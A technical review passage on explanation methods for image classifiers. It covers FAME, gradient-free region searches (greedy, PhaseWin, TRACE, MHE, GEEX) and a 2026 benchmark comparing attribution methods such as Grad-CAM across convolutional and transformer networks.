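FAME takes its update rule from an attack in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) altered photographs so that a network's internal features for one person matched those of another, and people could rarely see the changes. They started with one photograph of each of 12 celebrities and tried to impersonate each of about 2,600 people. About 98% of attempts succeeded against a network that classified faces directly, and all succeeded against systems that compared embeddings.

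If such faint changes can make the network identify one person as another, the altered pixels may show how to fool it and reveal little about how it recognised the original. For example, let $f = x_1 - x_2$ be a classifier's output for "dog", where $x_1 = 1$ is a visible dog and $x_2 = 0$ is a pattern that counts against "dog" and is absent from the photograph. FAME erases the dog and adds the pattern at the same rate, so it gives both places the same score. Hiding the second place would not change $f$, because the pattern is already absent. FAME correctly shows that the classifier is sensitive to that place, but the original prediction did not rely on anything there.

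Unlike the LOTS attack, which stops as soon as it succeeds, FAME always takes 500 steps. Rozsa and colleagues abandoned attempts after 500 steps because they found that longer runs left highly visible changes, so a finished FAME image may have changed far more than an ordinary adversarial image. This makes it less likely that the heatmap reflects only faint noise. The drawback is that, once the label has changed, the remaining steps show how to lower the "dog" score of an image that the classifier already labels as something else. In their supplement, Zhang and Günther observe that steps beyond 300 mainly add background to the heatmap, as one would expect if FAME had started to add evidence against the class.

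The ROAD results and the insertion results on faces are somewhat reassuring. ROAD's smooth fill is very different from an attack, and FAME's top pixels still mattered more than Grad-CAM's. The objection is only partly answered for ImageNet photographs, because they lack an insertion test. As with an I-GOS mask, a user can check a single heatmap by blurring the marked region, then blurring everything else instead.

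### Time, blur and stability

Zhang and Günther report that running 500 steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50 took 9,552 seconds, or 9.6 seconds per image. With 100 steps, each image takes 2.0 seconds. They say the heatmaps settle between 75 and 200 steps, so most of the default 500 steps add little or make the map worse. They give no ROAD scores for shorter runs, which would show whether 100 steps are enough.

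For face pairs, FAME took 3.0 seconds, CorrRISE 10.6 and Grad-CAM 0.5. These times come from running everything in sequence, which favours FAME, because CorrRISE could process many masks at once, while each FAME step depends on the one before. Oddly, a face pair took a third as long as one ImageNet photograph on a shallower network, though smaller face images could account for some of this.

Zhang and Günther chose the blur's width by eye after comparing several on one photograph of a face. They describe a narrower blur as a good balance between smoothness and detail, but used a width of 7.7 to make the maps easier to compare with those of the Grad-CAM family. This blur turns a single changed pixel into a spot about 18 pixels wide at half its peak value. The final heatmap is therefore finer than Grad-CAM's 32-pixel squares on ResNet50, but much coarser than single pixels. It is unknown how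 the ROAD scores depend on the blur.

The FAME paper does not test the method on vision transformers. FAME needs only gradients at the pixels, so it should run on transformers too, and the question it addresses is at least as pressing there. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that it is unclear whether positions in a transformer's feature map correspond at all to the pixels at the same place in the image.

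FAME has no random step, so repeated runs on the same image should give the same heatmap. Zhang and Günther call the maps stable because they look alike across networks and settings, which is a different property from stability under small changes to the image. They do not measure the latter in the paper or its supplement. A small difference between two images could grow over 500 steps, or the blur could hide it. Measuring max-sensitivity with 50 nearby images would take about eight minutes per photograph at the default settings, and less than two minutes with 100 steps.

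## TRACE and other searches that use no gradients

FAME and the other hybrids use gradients to guess which changes to an image matter. If fidelity means how the class score responds when parts of an image appear or disappear, a program can skip the guess, run the classifier on partly hidden images, and search directly for the regions with the largest effect. Such a search needs only the input images and the output scores, so gradients that have dropped to zero do not affect it. But 50 regions can be hidden in about $10^{15}$ combinations, so its usefulness depends on how well it does with a few hundred or a few thousand forward passes.

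### Greedy region search

Greedy search ranks regions one at a time. It first tests every region alone and keeps the best. It then tests each remaining region together with those already chosen, keeps the best, and repeats until all regions are ranked. At one forward pass per test, ranking 64 regions takes 64 + 63 + ... + 1 = 2,080 passes. Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the total.

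Most versions need two passes per test. If $G(S)$ is the class score with only the regions in $S$ visible, and $U$ is the set of all regions, the search maximises

$$F(S) = G(S) + G(U) - G(U\setminus S).$$

The first term measures whether $S$ is enough for the prediction, and the other two measure how far the score falls when $S$ is hidden. At two passes per test, 64 regions take 4,160 passes. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,100 passes for 100 regions, which is also two per test.

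This score handles the two-dog example well. With a tree as the third region, either dog alone gives $F = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and the tree alone gives $F = 0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, so the search picks a dog first. Adding the other dog then raises $F$ to 2, while adding the tree leaves it at 1. The search therefore ranks both dogs above the tree, whereas the plain gradient and occlusion both gave a blank map.

Greedy search can still fail when the classifier needs to see two regions together. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only if its head and body are both visible, and the photograph shows two dogs. Showing only one part gives a score of 0, and hiding one part leaves the other dog intact. All four parts have an $F$ of 0, the same as the tree, so the search has to pick its first region arbitrarily.

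No general theorem rules out such failures. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), the conference version of the PhaseWin work, relied on a classic result that greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. That result requires diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the extended version, Gu and colleagues proved that $F$ has this property only in the trivial case where each region adds a fixed amount whatever else is visible. This is because the scores of a set and its complement always add up to $2G(U)$, so if $F$ had diminishing returns, it would also need to have growing returns.

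Greedy search can also depend on gradients. *Less is More* (2024), which applied it to image classifiers, first scores a grid of patches with an existing explanation method, then groups patches of similar importance into regions. If that method uses gradients, the search depends on them too. A follow-up with the same short title, *Less is More* (2025), recommends using superpixels, regular patches or the output of Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that outlines objects, as regions.

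### PhaseWin

Greedy search wastes most of its passes on retesting regions that had no chance of coming next. PhaseWin avoids much of this by working in phases:

1. Test every remaining region together with those already chosen, and accept the one with the largest gain.
2. Compare the other gains with the winner's. High gains put a region on a shortlist, very low ones remove it from the search, and the rest wait for the next phase.
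3. Retest only the leading candidates on the shortlist, usually from a window of 16, and accept or postpone them.
4. Start a new phase when a retested gain is too far below the current reference gain.

Each phase begins with one full scan of the remaining regions. If the image contains $q$ separate pieces of evidence, and further regions from the same piece add little, the search needs at most $q+1$ phases. For a fixed $q$, the number of passes then grows in proportion to the number of regions. In a test on an object detector, doubling the regions from 50 to 100 raised the average number of passes from 537 to 1,193 for PhaseWin and from 2,549 to 10,100 for greedy search.

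The saving is smaller for image classifiers. Gu and colleagues requested 50 superpixels per image and tested 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on each of three networks, a ResNet-101 and two versions of CLIP (the vision transformer ViT-L/14 and the convolutional RN101). PhaseWin used about half as many passes as greedy search, but its insertion score was lower on all three networks: 0.799 against 0.824 on ViT-L/14, 0.598 against 0.653 on RN101, and 0.767 against 0.793 on ResNet-101.

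Much of this gap comes from a minority of images. Over 27,000 comparisons, which also included misclassified photographs, greedy search led PhaseWin by more than 0.1 on 13.1% of images, and those images contributed 53.7% of its total advantage. Gu and colleagues attribute the large gaps to superpixels that split the evidence into fragments. Greedy search recovers because it keeps retesting every fragment, but PhaseWin may select the decisive one late. In the three worst cases, PhaseWin matched greedy search when the image was divided more coarsely.

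They conclude that greedy search has no broad advantage, because the gap is within 0.02 once the extreme cases are excluded. But excluding the images on which one method wins by the most will always make the two look similar. A user also can't tell which images are affected without running the slower search.

### TRACE and CoPAIR

Greedy search and PhaseWin add one region at a time, so both can miss regions that matter only in combination. TRACE, by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, tests whole masks of a fixed size. With 8 visible regions out of 64, there are about 4.4 billion possible masks, and TRACE samples 160 of them:

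1. Give every region the same sampling weight.
2. Draw 32 masks, each with exactly 8 visible regions.
3. Run the network on each masked image. The mask's score is the probability of the class.
4. Keep the best 7 masks and count how often each region appears in them.
5. Raise the weights of common regions and lower those of rare ones.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been five rounds, and return the best mask seen.

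If region $i$ appears in a fraction $\hat p_i$ of the best masks, the update is

$$\tilde p_i = 0.95\,\hat p_i + 0.05\cdot\tfrac{8}{64}, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow 0.3\,\theta_i + 0.7\,\ln\frac{\tilde p_i}{1-\tilde p_i}.$$

The chance of drawing region $i$ first is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, and every $\theta_i$ starts at 0. After one round, a region that was in five of the best seven masks has $\theta_i = 0.54$, and one that was in none has $\theta_i = -3.55$. The region that was in five masks is then about 60 times as likely as the other to be drawn first.

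In the example with two dogs that each need a head and a body, a mask of two regions can contain one complete dog and score 1 immediately. TRACE would then favour those two regions in later rounds, whereas greedy search had no basis for choosing between regions.

A TRACE mask can serve as the explanation by itself or as a starting point for greedy search or PhaseWin. In the second case, the program ranks the regions inside the mask and keeps the shortest run that reaches 80% of the mask's score. The slower search then ranks all remaining regions.

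CoPAIR is a simpler way to find a starting point for the search. It merges the 64 regions into 16 larger groups, tests each group alone, and then tests pairs of the best ones. Testing pairs captures some effects of combining groups, and larger groups are less likely to split the evidence. But a group can include irrelevant background, so CoPAIR is less suited to producing compact explanations.

### Results on ImageNet

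The table gives results for correctly classified images with 64 regions. Each score cell shows the deletion score, then the insertion score. The last column gives the average number of forward passes on CLIP RN101 and on ResNet-101. The RISE count comes from the PhaseWin experiments.

| Method | CLIP RN101 | ResNet-101 | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.210 / 0.339 | 0.375 / 0.466 | – |
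| iGOS++ | 0.193 / 0.259 | 0.356 / 0.484 | – |
| RISE | 0.111 / 0.450 | 0.248 / 0.622 | 5,000 |
| PhaseWin | 0.050 / 0.569 | 0.148 / 0.804 | 1,790; 1,750 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.075 / 0.638 | 0.158 / 0.821 | 1,760; 1,520 |
| Greedy | 0.046 / 0.668 | 0.130 / 0.841 | 4,080; 4,080 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.072 / 0.685 | 0.142 / 0.848 | 3,580; 3,730 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.075 / 0.704 | 0.145 / 0.839 | 3,390; 3,650 |

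Starting greedy search from a TRACE mask raised its insertion score on CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868. On a sample of 100 images, it also reduced the number of passes from 4,112 to 3,733. The PhaseWin experiments used the same network with slightly coarser regions, and gave insertion scores of 0.440 for the plain gradient, 0.522 for iGOS++, 0.636 for RISE and 0.824 for greedy search.

The searches score far higher than the other methods, and their lead is larger when the classifier is wrong, which is where I-GOS performs poorly. Gu and colleagues took 2,000 photographs that ViT-L/14 had misclassified and looked for the regions that supported the wrong label. Greedy search had an insertion score of 0.684 and PhaseWin 0.642, compared with 0.413 for RISE and 0.304 for iGOS++.

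These comparisons probably make the gradient-based methods look worse than they are. iGOS++, the only hybrid in the table, scored 0.484 on ResNet-101, although its developers report 0.72 on ResNet50 with their own settings. The plain gradient is a very weak baseline on ViT-L/14, where its deletion score (0.478) was higher than its insertion score (0.440). If both tests use the same fill, as the formula for $F$ implies, a random order would get the same average score on both, so the gradient ranked regions slightly worse than chance. The searches have not yet been compared with SISE, Group-CAM or FAME in this kind of test.

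TRACE itself adds little to greedy search. It scores masks only by the probability they preserve, not by the drop when they are hidden, so insertion improved on all three networks but deletion got worse. When deletion is subtracted from insertion, TRACE followed by greedy search scores 0.613 on RN101 and 0.706 on ResNet-101, slightly below greedy search alone (0.622 and 0.711). It scores higher only on the ViT-L/14 sample, by 0.752 to 0.731.

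It is also unclear how much shifting the weights helps. In the ViT-L/14 sample, Gu and colleagues got an insertion score of 0.846 from a single round of 32 masks, in which the weights could not guide the sampling. Five rounds of 8 masks scored 0.841, and the standard five rounds of 32 scored 0.872. The TRACE experiments don't include a single round of 160 masks, the same total as the standard setting, which would settle the question.

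### Repairing answers from vision-language models

Greedy search seems wasteful when a user wants only a few decisive regions. A TRACE mask takes only about 165 forward passes to compute. Gu and colleagues tested these masks on two models that answer questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They used questions that the models had answered wrongly in RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph.

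For each case, TRACE searched for ten regions that made the correct answer as probable as possible when the rest of the picture was hidden. With only those regions visible, Qwen answered correctly in 255 of 270 cases (94.44%) and LLaVA in 288 of 300 (96.00%). CoPAIR masks corrected the answer in 84% of cases for Qwen and 83% for LLaVA. iGOS++ masks did so in 73% and 70%, even though the iGOS++ test tried masks of every size. Greedy search, also trying every size, corrected 99% on both models but needed more than 4,000 passes.

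"Repair" here means changing one answer by hiding part of one picture. The model stays the same, and the search must be given the right answer beforehand. High repair rates are also weaker evidence of a good explanation than they appear. If a model wrongly detects a dog, hiding 54 of 64 regions may be enough to reverse its answer, whichever regions remain. A comparison with masks that keep ten random regions would show how often this happens, but the results don't include one.

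The experiment does show that avoiding gradients saves memory, since backward passes must store intermediate results. On LLaVA, iGOS++ needed 93.9 gigabytes, or 18.9 with memory-saving settings, and TRACE needed 13.4. Both took about 22 seconds per case.

### MHE

All the searches above look for regions that produce a high score. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* (2026) argues that this overlooks evidence against the class. Its method, the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer (MHE), looks for masks that keep the score close to its original value. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, the cat might lower the probability of "dog" to 0.7. RISE would give the most weight to masks that hide the cat and raise the probability, whereas MHE would look for masks that keep it near 0.7, which may leave both animals visible.

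MHE starts with a random 8 × 8 mask and repeatedly proposes a changed version. Let $d_i$ be the gap between the original class score and the score under the current mask, and $d_j$ the gap under the proposed one. MHE rejects the proposal if $d_j$ is 0.1 or more, and otherwise accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{e^{-d_j}\,Q(j,i)}{e^{-d_i}\,Q(i,j)}\right).$$

The $Q$ terms correct for changes that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. Once both gaps are below 0.1, the exponentials can lower the acceptance probability by at most 10%, so the fixed limit of 0.1 mostly determines which masks are accepted. The heatmap is the sum of the accepted masks, each multiplied by its class score.

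In the MHE supplement, localisation and the gap between the heatmap's class score and the original score barely change after 1,000 rounds, while deletion and insertion still improve gradually. The supplement recommends 1,000 rounds for easy images and 4,000 for hard ones. These results are averages over many images, and individual maps could vary more. Each MHE mask is a modified copy of an earlier one, so 4,000 of them contain less independent information than 4,000 RISE masks.

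MHE preserved the class score better than RISE on bird photographs with ResNet50. Keeping only the regions each method marked changed the score by an average of 0.134 for MHE and 0.233 for RISE. On ordinary ImageNet tests with the same network, RISE was better on both deletion (0.085 against 0.107) and insertion (0.755 against 0.700), as expected, since it seeks only supporting evidence. An MHE map alone doesn't show whether a bright area marks evidence for or against the class.

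It is also slow, because each proposal depends on the last accepted mask. One image took 61.5 seconds on an Nvidia V100 card. RISE took 50.8 seconds with one mask at a time and 4.2 seconds with 100 at once, and Grad-CAM took 0.1 seconds.

### GEEX, which estimates gradients from scores

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) introduces GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), which produces gradient-like heatmaps from forward passes alone. It is meant for users who want the detail of a gradient map but can't look inside the network. In tests on images, it did better than other methods without access to the network's internals and was competitive with methods that had full access.

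The general idea of gradient estimation is to change the input at random and see which changes go with a higher score. With random noise $u$ of standard deviation 1 for each input value, and a step size $\sigma$,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+\sigma u)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,u\right].$$

SmoothGrad converges to the left-hand side, and the right-hand side can be estimated from the classifier's scores alone. So in principle, enough forward passes can replace access to the gradients.

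Estimating a gradient from samples takes many passes through the classifier when the input is large. For a linear classifier with $d$ input values, the squared error of an estimate from $N$ samples is $(d+1)/N$ times the squared length of the gradient. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so reducing the typical error to half the gradient's length would take about 600,000 passes. With 64 regions that each change as a unit, it would take 260. Gradient-free methods therefore have a strong reason to use a small number of regions, or to make some other assumption about which pixels act together.

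An accurate estimate of the gradient also has the gradient's weaknesses. When $\sigma$ is small, the estimate in the two-dog example is zero, like the gradient. A larger $\sigma$ can avoid this, but the result then explains a smoothed version of the classifier, as with SmoothGrad.

### Whether the high scores mean higher fidelity

Greedy search chooses regions by the class score with those regions visible and hidden, and the insertion and deletion tests average nearly the same quantities. Its high scores on those tests are therefore unsurprising, and other measures are more informative. Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, a version of the faithfulness correlation. On ViT-L/14, the plain gradient scored 0.188, greedy search 0.174 and RISE 0.151. On RN101, iGOS++ scored 0.222, greedy search 0.210 and the gradient 0.208. Greedy search's large lead on insertion disappears on μ-fidelity,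 but the comparison is somewhat unfair because greedy search ranks regions, while μ-fidelity also depends on the size of each value.

Localisation provides modest support for the searches. In the object-detection test with 50 regions, the top point of the greedy map fell on the object 98.4% of the time, compared with 95.0% for RISE. But a classifier may depend on the background. This matters for the images with the largest gaps between greedy search and PhaseWin, where Gu and colleagues describe the regions that greedy search recovered as unstable background fragments. An insertion score can't show whether the network relied on these fragments in the original photograph or whether a few of them on an empty canvas happened to look like the class.

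The case for these searches is weakest on stability. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE's results vary between runs and call the variation small, but they give no figure, and their main experiments use a single random seed. The sampling gives reason to expect different masks from different seeds. In the first round, a region has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in each mask, so an irrelevant region is absent from all of the best seven masks 39% of the time. A useful region that appears twice as often in good masks is still absent from all seven about 13% of the time, and its weight then drops sharply.

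One ablation gives indirect evidence of how much the masks can vary. When the mask size changed from 8 to 10 regions, with the same seed, only 46% of the top 8 regions in the larger mask were also in the smaller one. Chance would give 12.5%, so the masks are far from arbitrary, but a user who cares about the exact regions should run TRACE several times. Different runs could have almost identical insertion scores even if their masks differ, since many images have more than one sufficient region.

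Greedy search has no random step, so it gives the same order each time for the same image and regions. Small changes to the image could still change the order if they move the superpixel boundaries or reverse a near-tie between two regions. Neither the PhaseWin paper nor the TRACE paper reports max-sensitivity.

Finally, all these searches can only choose among regions fixed in advance. With 64 regions on a 224 × 224 image, the average region covers 784 pixels, not much less than one of Grad-CAM's 32 × 32 squares on a ResNet. Superpixels follow edges better than squares, but a search can't separate a small watermark from the grass if both are in the same region. Finer divisions help only a little for the extra computation they need. In the object-detection test, going from 50 to 100 regions raised greedy search's insertion score from 0.520 to 0.546 but took four times as many passes.

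## A 2026 comparison of thirteen methods on eight networks

Most of the results so far come from convolutional networks such as ResNet50 and VGG16, and nearly every paper used its own settings. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark that keeps the settings fixed and varies the network. They explained the predicted class for the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes the exact outline of each object.

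ResNet-50 is the only purely convolutional network in the benchmark. The other seven use attention to exchange information between parts of the image. In ViT-B/16, every patch can draw on every other patch. Swin-B restricts the exchange to local windows, PVT-v2 lets each patch draw on a coarser version of the whole image, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid across the image. MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolutions. EfficientViT-B1 and B2 use linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention.

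The methods are the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, occlusion, RISE, LIME and two methods that trace attention. The attention methods work only on ViT-B/16, so comparisons across networks cover the other eleven.

### Rankings change between networks

The highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the object's box for 98% of photographs on ResNet-50. On EfficientViT-B2 it did so for 55%, compared with 61% for random points, and Grad-CAM dropped to last place. The rank correlation on this test averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means that two networks put the methods in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

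The paper gives this correlation only for the pointing game, but it also reports a Friedman test for each measure, which checks whether the networks rank the methods more consistently than chance would. With 8 networks and 11 methods, the test statistic $\chi^2$ converts directly into an average rank correlation:

$$\bar r = \frac{\chi^2/10 - 1}{7}.$$

For the pointing game, $\chi^2$ is 34.6, which gives 0.35 as reported. The other measures give:

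| Measure | Average rank correlation | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.74 | below 0.0001 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.38 | below 0.0001 |
| Pointing game | 0.35 | 0.00015 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.02 | 0.57 |

Sparseness measures how concentrated a heatmap is. Its ranking of the methods transfers well between networks, partly because it depends on whether a method works with pixels, patches or a coarse grid, and that is the same on every network. The rankings from the two fidelity measures transfer worst, but noisy measures would also give low correlations, even if the true order of the methods never changed.

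Noise affects the pointing game too. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored 0.92 or more, so small differences decide their order. Some scores may come from fewer photographs than the stated 1,000. All 33 pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 photographs. With 1,000, about half should end in an odd digit. The faithfulness correlations are also consistent with 50 photographs. Their averages typically differ from zero by 0.031, and chance alone would produce about 0.033 with 50 photographs but only 0.007 with 1,000. With 50 photographs, a pointing-game score of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.13.

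In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 methods using 20 measures. Their image networks were two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They found that rankings mostly carried over between networks, a more optimistic conclusion than that of Nishankar and colleagues. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network by special rules. Their study has no localisation measure and no network with linear attention, so it leaves out the conditions in which Nishankar and colleagues found the largest reversals. In both studies, Grad-CAM's rank depended heavily on the network.

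A third benchmark shows that the type of image also matters. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods with six measures on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. Over all the images, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 and second from last on a vision transformer. On ImageNet alone, it ranked third on the transformer and tied for third on ResNet-50, so the medical images account for its low overall rank on the transformer. The methods' ImageNet rankings had a rank correlation of 0.65 between those two networks, but only 0.35 between ResNet-50 and CLIP. CLIP's image network has the same design as the transformer, but it learned from captions instead of class labels.

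### Why Grad-CAM fails on linear attention

Attention works by comparing a query $Q_i$ from one location with a key $K_j$ from every location, and the similarity decides how much information location $i$ takes from location $j$. Ordinary attention measures similarity with an exponential. Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, use a simpler product:

$$\text{ordinary: } \exp\!\big(Q_i K_j^{T}/\sqrt d\big), \qquad \text{linear: } \mathrm{ReLU}(Q_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(K_j)^{T}.$$

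Here $d$ is the length of each query. With the linear version, the network can sum over all locations once and reuse the result for every query, so computation grows in proportion to the number of locations instead of its square. However, linear attention cannot focus sharply, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one location in a 7 × 7 grid has a similarity of 8 before any exponential and the other 48 have a similarity of 2. Ordinary attention takes 89% of its information from that location, and linear attention takes 8%.

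Nishankar and colleagues argue that this flattens the final feature maps. In a check on 20 images, feature strength varied about half as much across the grid in EfficientViT as in Swin (0.29 against 0.56, as a fraction of the average). Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight and adds the weighted maps together, so when the maps are nearly flat, small differences determine where the peak falls. Grad-CAM placed 58% of its heatmap's total value inside the object's outline on ResNet-50, 39% on EfficientViT-B1 and 27% on EfficientViT-B2. An uninformative heatmap would place 18% there.

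This explanation is plausible, but both networks with linear attention belong to the same family, so some other feature of their design could be responsible. EfficientViT uses linear attention only in the last two of its four stages, so applying Grad-CAM to an earlier stage would test the explanation. The benchmark uses only one layer per network.

Poor localisation also doesn't prove that these heatmaps misrepresent the classifier. Grad-CAM's faithfulness estimates on the two EfficientViT networks were 0.149 and 0.114, third among the eleven methods on both. On MaxViT-S, where its pointing-game score was a perfect 1.00, its faithfulness estimate was −0.093. The estimate may be too noisy to settle this, but "fails" here means only that the heatmaps miss the object and change a lot between similar images (max-sensitivities of 1.19 and 1.70).

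### Why Grad-CAM++ fails on global attention

Grad-CAM++ has a different problem, which comes from a division. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted small objects to show up as well as large ones, so they replaced Grad-CAM's plain average of gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones. If only linear or ReLU layers follow the feature maps, the weight of a cell is

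$$\alpha = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum A} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum A},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the logit at that cell and $\sum A$ is the total activation of the feature map.

Activations are never negative after a ReLU, and only positive gradients count, so the denominator is at least 2. Transformer activations can be negative, which can bring the denominator close to zero. For a gradient of 0.1, the weight is 10 when the total activation is −19, 100 when it is −19.9, and −100 when it is −20.1. A barely visible change to the image could therefore transform the heatmap.

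The benchmark results fit this account. The max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16, and its pointing-game score fell from 0.97 to 0.49. Nishankar and colleagues then repeated the stability test on 100 photographs. On ViT-B/16, the median score was 2.0 and the worst was 523, so a few photographs dominate the average. On MaxViT-S, 78 of the 100 photographs produced no usable Grad-CAM++ map.

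They attribute the near-zero denominators to global attention, because it connects every location to every other. This part of the argument is weaker. The sum in the formula adds up activations, and the gradient it multiplies belongs to one cell, so attention affects the denominator only indirectly. PVT-v2 also lets each location draw on the whole image, yet Grad-CAM++ was as stable there as Grad-CAM. The layers after the feature maps may matter more, though the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If a network averages each feature map and then applies one linear layer, $g\sum A$ is that map's contribution to the logit, which is unlikely to be near −2 when hundreds of maps contribute to the logit.

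The repeat test also lowered the score for ordinary Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 from 1.94 to 0.27. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. With the lower score, Grad-CAM would rank second on that network instead of seventh.

Such choices are a general problem for Grad-CAM on transformers. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, count well over 100 plausible versions for ViT-B/16 alone, since 12 layers, six places to read features in each layer and two ways of weighting gradients already give 144. On one photograph of a terrier, some versions marked the object and others looked almost inverted, and intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues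 state which layers they used, but they followed a standard choice for each network and did not look for a better one, so their results depend on that choice as much as on the method.

### Whether cost buys fidelity

Under the title "Cost buys no fidelity", Nishankar and colleagues plot the average pointing-game score, which measures localisation, against running time. They consider localisation more informative here because the faithfulness correlation could not separate the methods (p = 0.57). The correlation scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, roughly what chance alone would produce.

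The table shows each method's average time, along with its pointing game and faithfulness estimate scores averaged over the eight networks. The last column gives each method's max-sensitivity rank among the eleven methods, averaged over the networks, where 1 is the most stable.

| Method | Time | Pointing game | Faithfulness estimate | Stability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 21 ms | 0.87 | −0.039 | 2.6 |
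| Grad-CAM | 27 ms | 0.88 | 0.057 | 4.4 |
| Plain gradient | 32 ms | 0.71 | 0.137 | 5.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 480 ms | 0.77 | 0.050 | 6.9 |
| RISE | 670 ms | 0.78 | 0.109 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 1.5 s | 0.87 | −0.066 | 9.9 |
| Occlusion | 11 s | 0.84 | 0.079 | 6.0 |

The localisation results support the claim. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did about as well as LIME in less than a fiftieth of the time, and slightly better than occlusion. But these scores come from the pointing game, which checks only whether one pixel falls inside a box that usually covers most of the photograph. Nishankar and colleagues prefer the measure based on the object's outline but did not compute it for occlusion, RISE or LIME, so the comparison of fast and slow methods depends on the measure they trust less.

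Localisation can also be a poor proxy for fidelity. Of the six methods with outline scores, VarGrad had the largest share of its heatmap on the object, 50% on average, and the plain gradient had the smallest, 36%. But the plain gradient had the highest average faithfulness estimate of all eleven methods, and VarGrad was near the bottom with −0.038.

Even so, the faithfulness estimate doesn't show that slow methods are more faithful. The plain gradient takes 32 milliseconds and has a higher average than RISE, although each scores higher on four of the eight networks. LIME is slower than RISE and has the lowest average. Among the fast methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM look best on localisation, but both score well below the plain gradient on the faithfulness estimate.

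Kowsar and colleagues found one case in which a slow method ranked first, which was occlusion on CLIP with all measures and image sets combined. Part of occlusion's success on ResNet-50, however, is suspect. They report a sensitivity of exactly zero and attribute it to the method's lack of random steps, but the output of a method without randomness can still change when the image changes. Nishankar and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.94 for occlusion on the same type of network.

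### A possible trade-off between fidelity and stability

Getting a heatmap that is both faithful and stable may take more computation than getting one that is only faithful or only stable. SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient on all eight networks, with max-sensitivity between 1.9 and 3.9 times lower. If the two methods were equally stable, the chance of one of them winning all eight comparisons would be 1 in 128. But SmoothGrad had the lower faithfulness estimate on six of the eight networks. RISE had the best stability rank and the second-highest faithfulness estimate, but it took 21 times as long as the plain gradient.

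The fidelity half of this trade-off is uncertain. Across all eleven methods, the differences on the faithfulness estimate have a p-value of 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. Nishankar and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive because eight networks give the test little power. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad differ by 4.5 places in average rank, less than the 5.34 needed for significance in the follow-up test. Most of the gap in their scores also comes from two networks, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. Without them, the plain gradient averages 0.094 and SmoothGrad 0.047.

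These results only partly match those of other studies. In Klein and colleagues' results for images, the plain gradient ranked 11th of 17 methods on the faithfulness estimate, and Grad-CAM ranked seventh. They also found that SmoothGrad did not substantially improve fidelity or stability, whereas Yeh and colleagues had found that smoothing halved max-sensitivity on ImageNet. Kowsar and colleagues report that infidelity varied little between methods while sensitivity varied a lot, and that a low score on one did not imply a low score on the other. However, they first scaled every heatmap to between 0 and 1. Infidelity depends on the size of the values, so this scaling may have hidden real differences.

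The stability of RISE also needs checking. In *Poly-CAM*, RISE was far less stable than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but in the 2026 comparison the two are close (0.33 and 0.27). Reusing the same masks for similar images could explain the discrepancy, but the 2026 paper does not say whether the random seed is reset for each image.

How the software scales the heatmaps could also matter. According to the paper, all values lie between 0 and 1. Two such maps with 50,176 pixels cannot be more than 224 apart, yet the worst Grad-CAM++ score was 523. So the repeat test, at least, must have scaled the maps or the distances differently. RISE's maps are by far the most uniform in the benchmark, with a sparseness of 0.02 to 0.04. Without scaling, such maps could score as stable because they contain little contrast.

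### What the times and scores leave open

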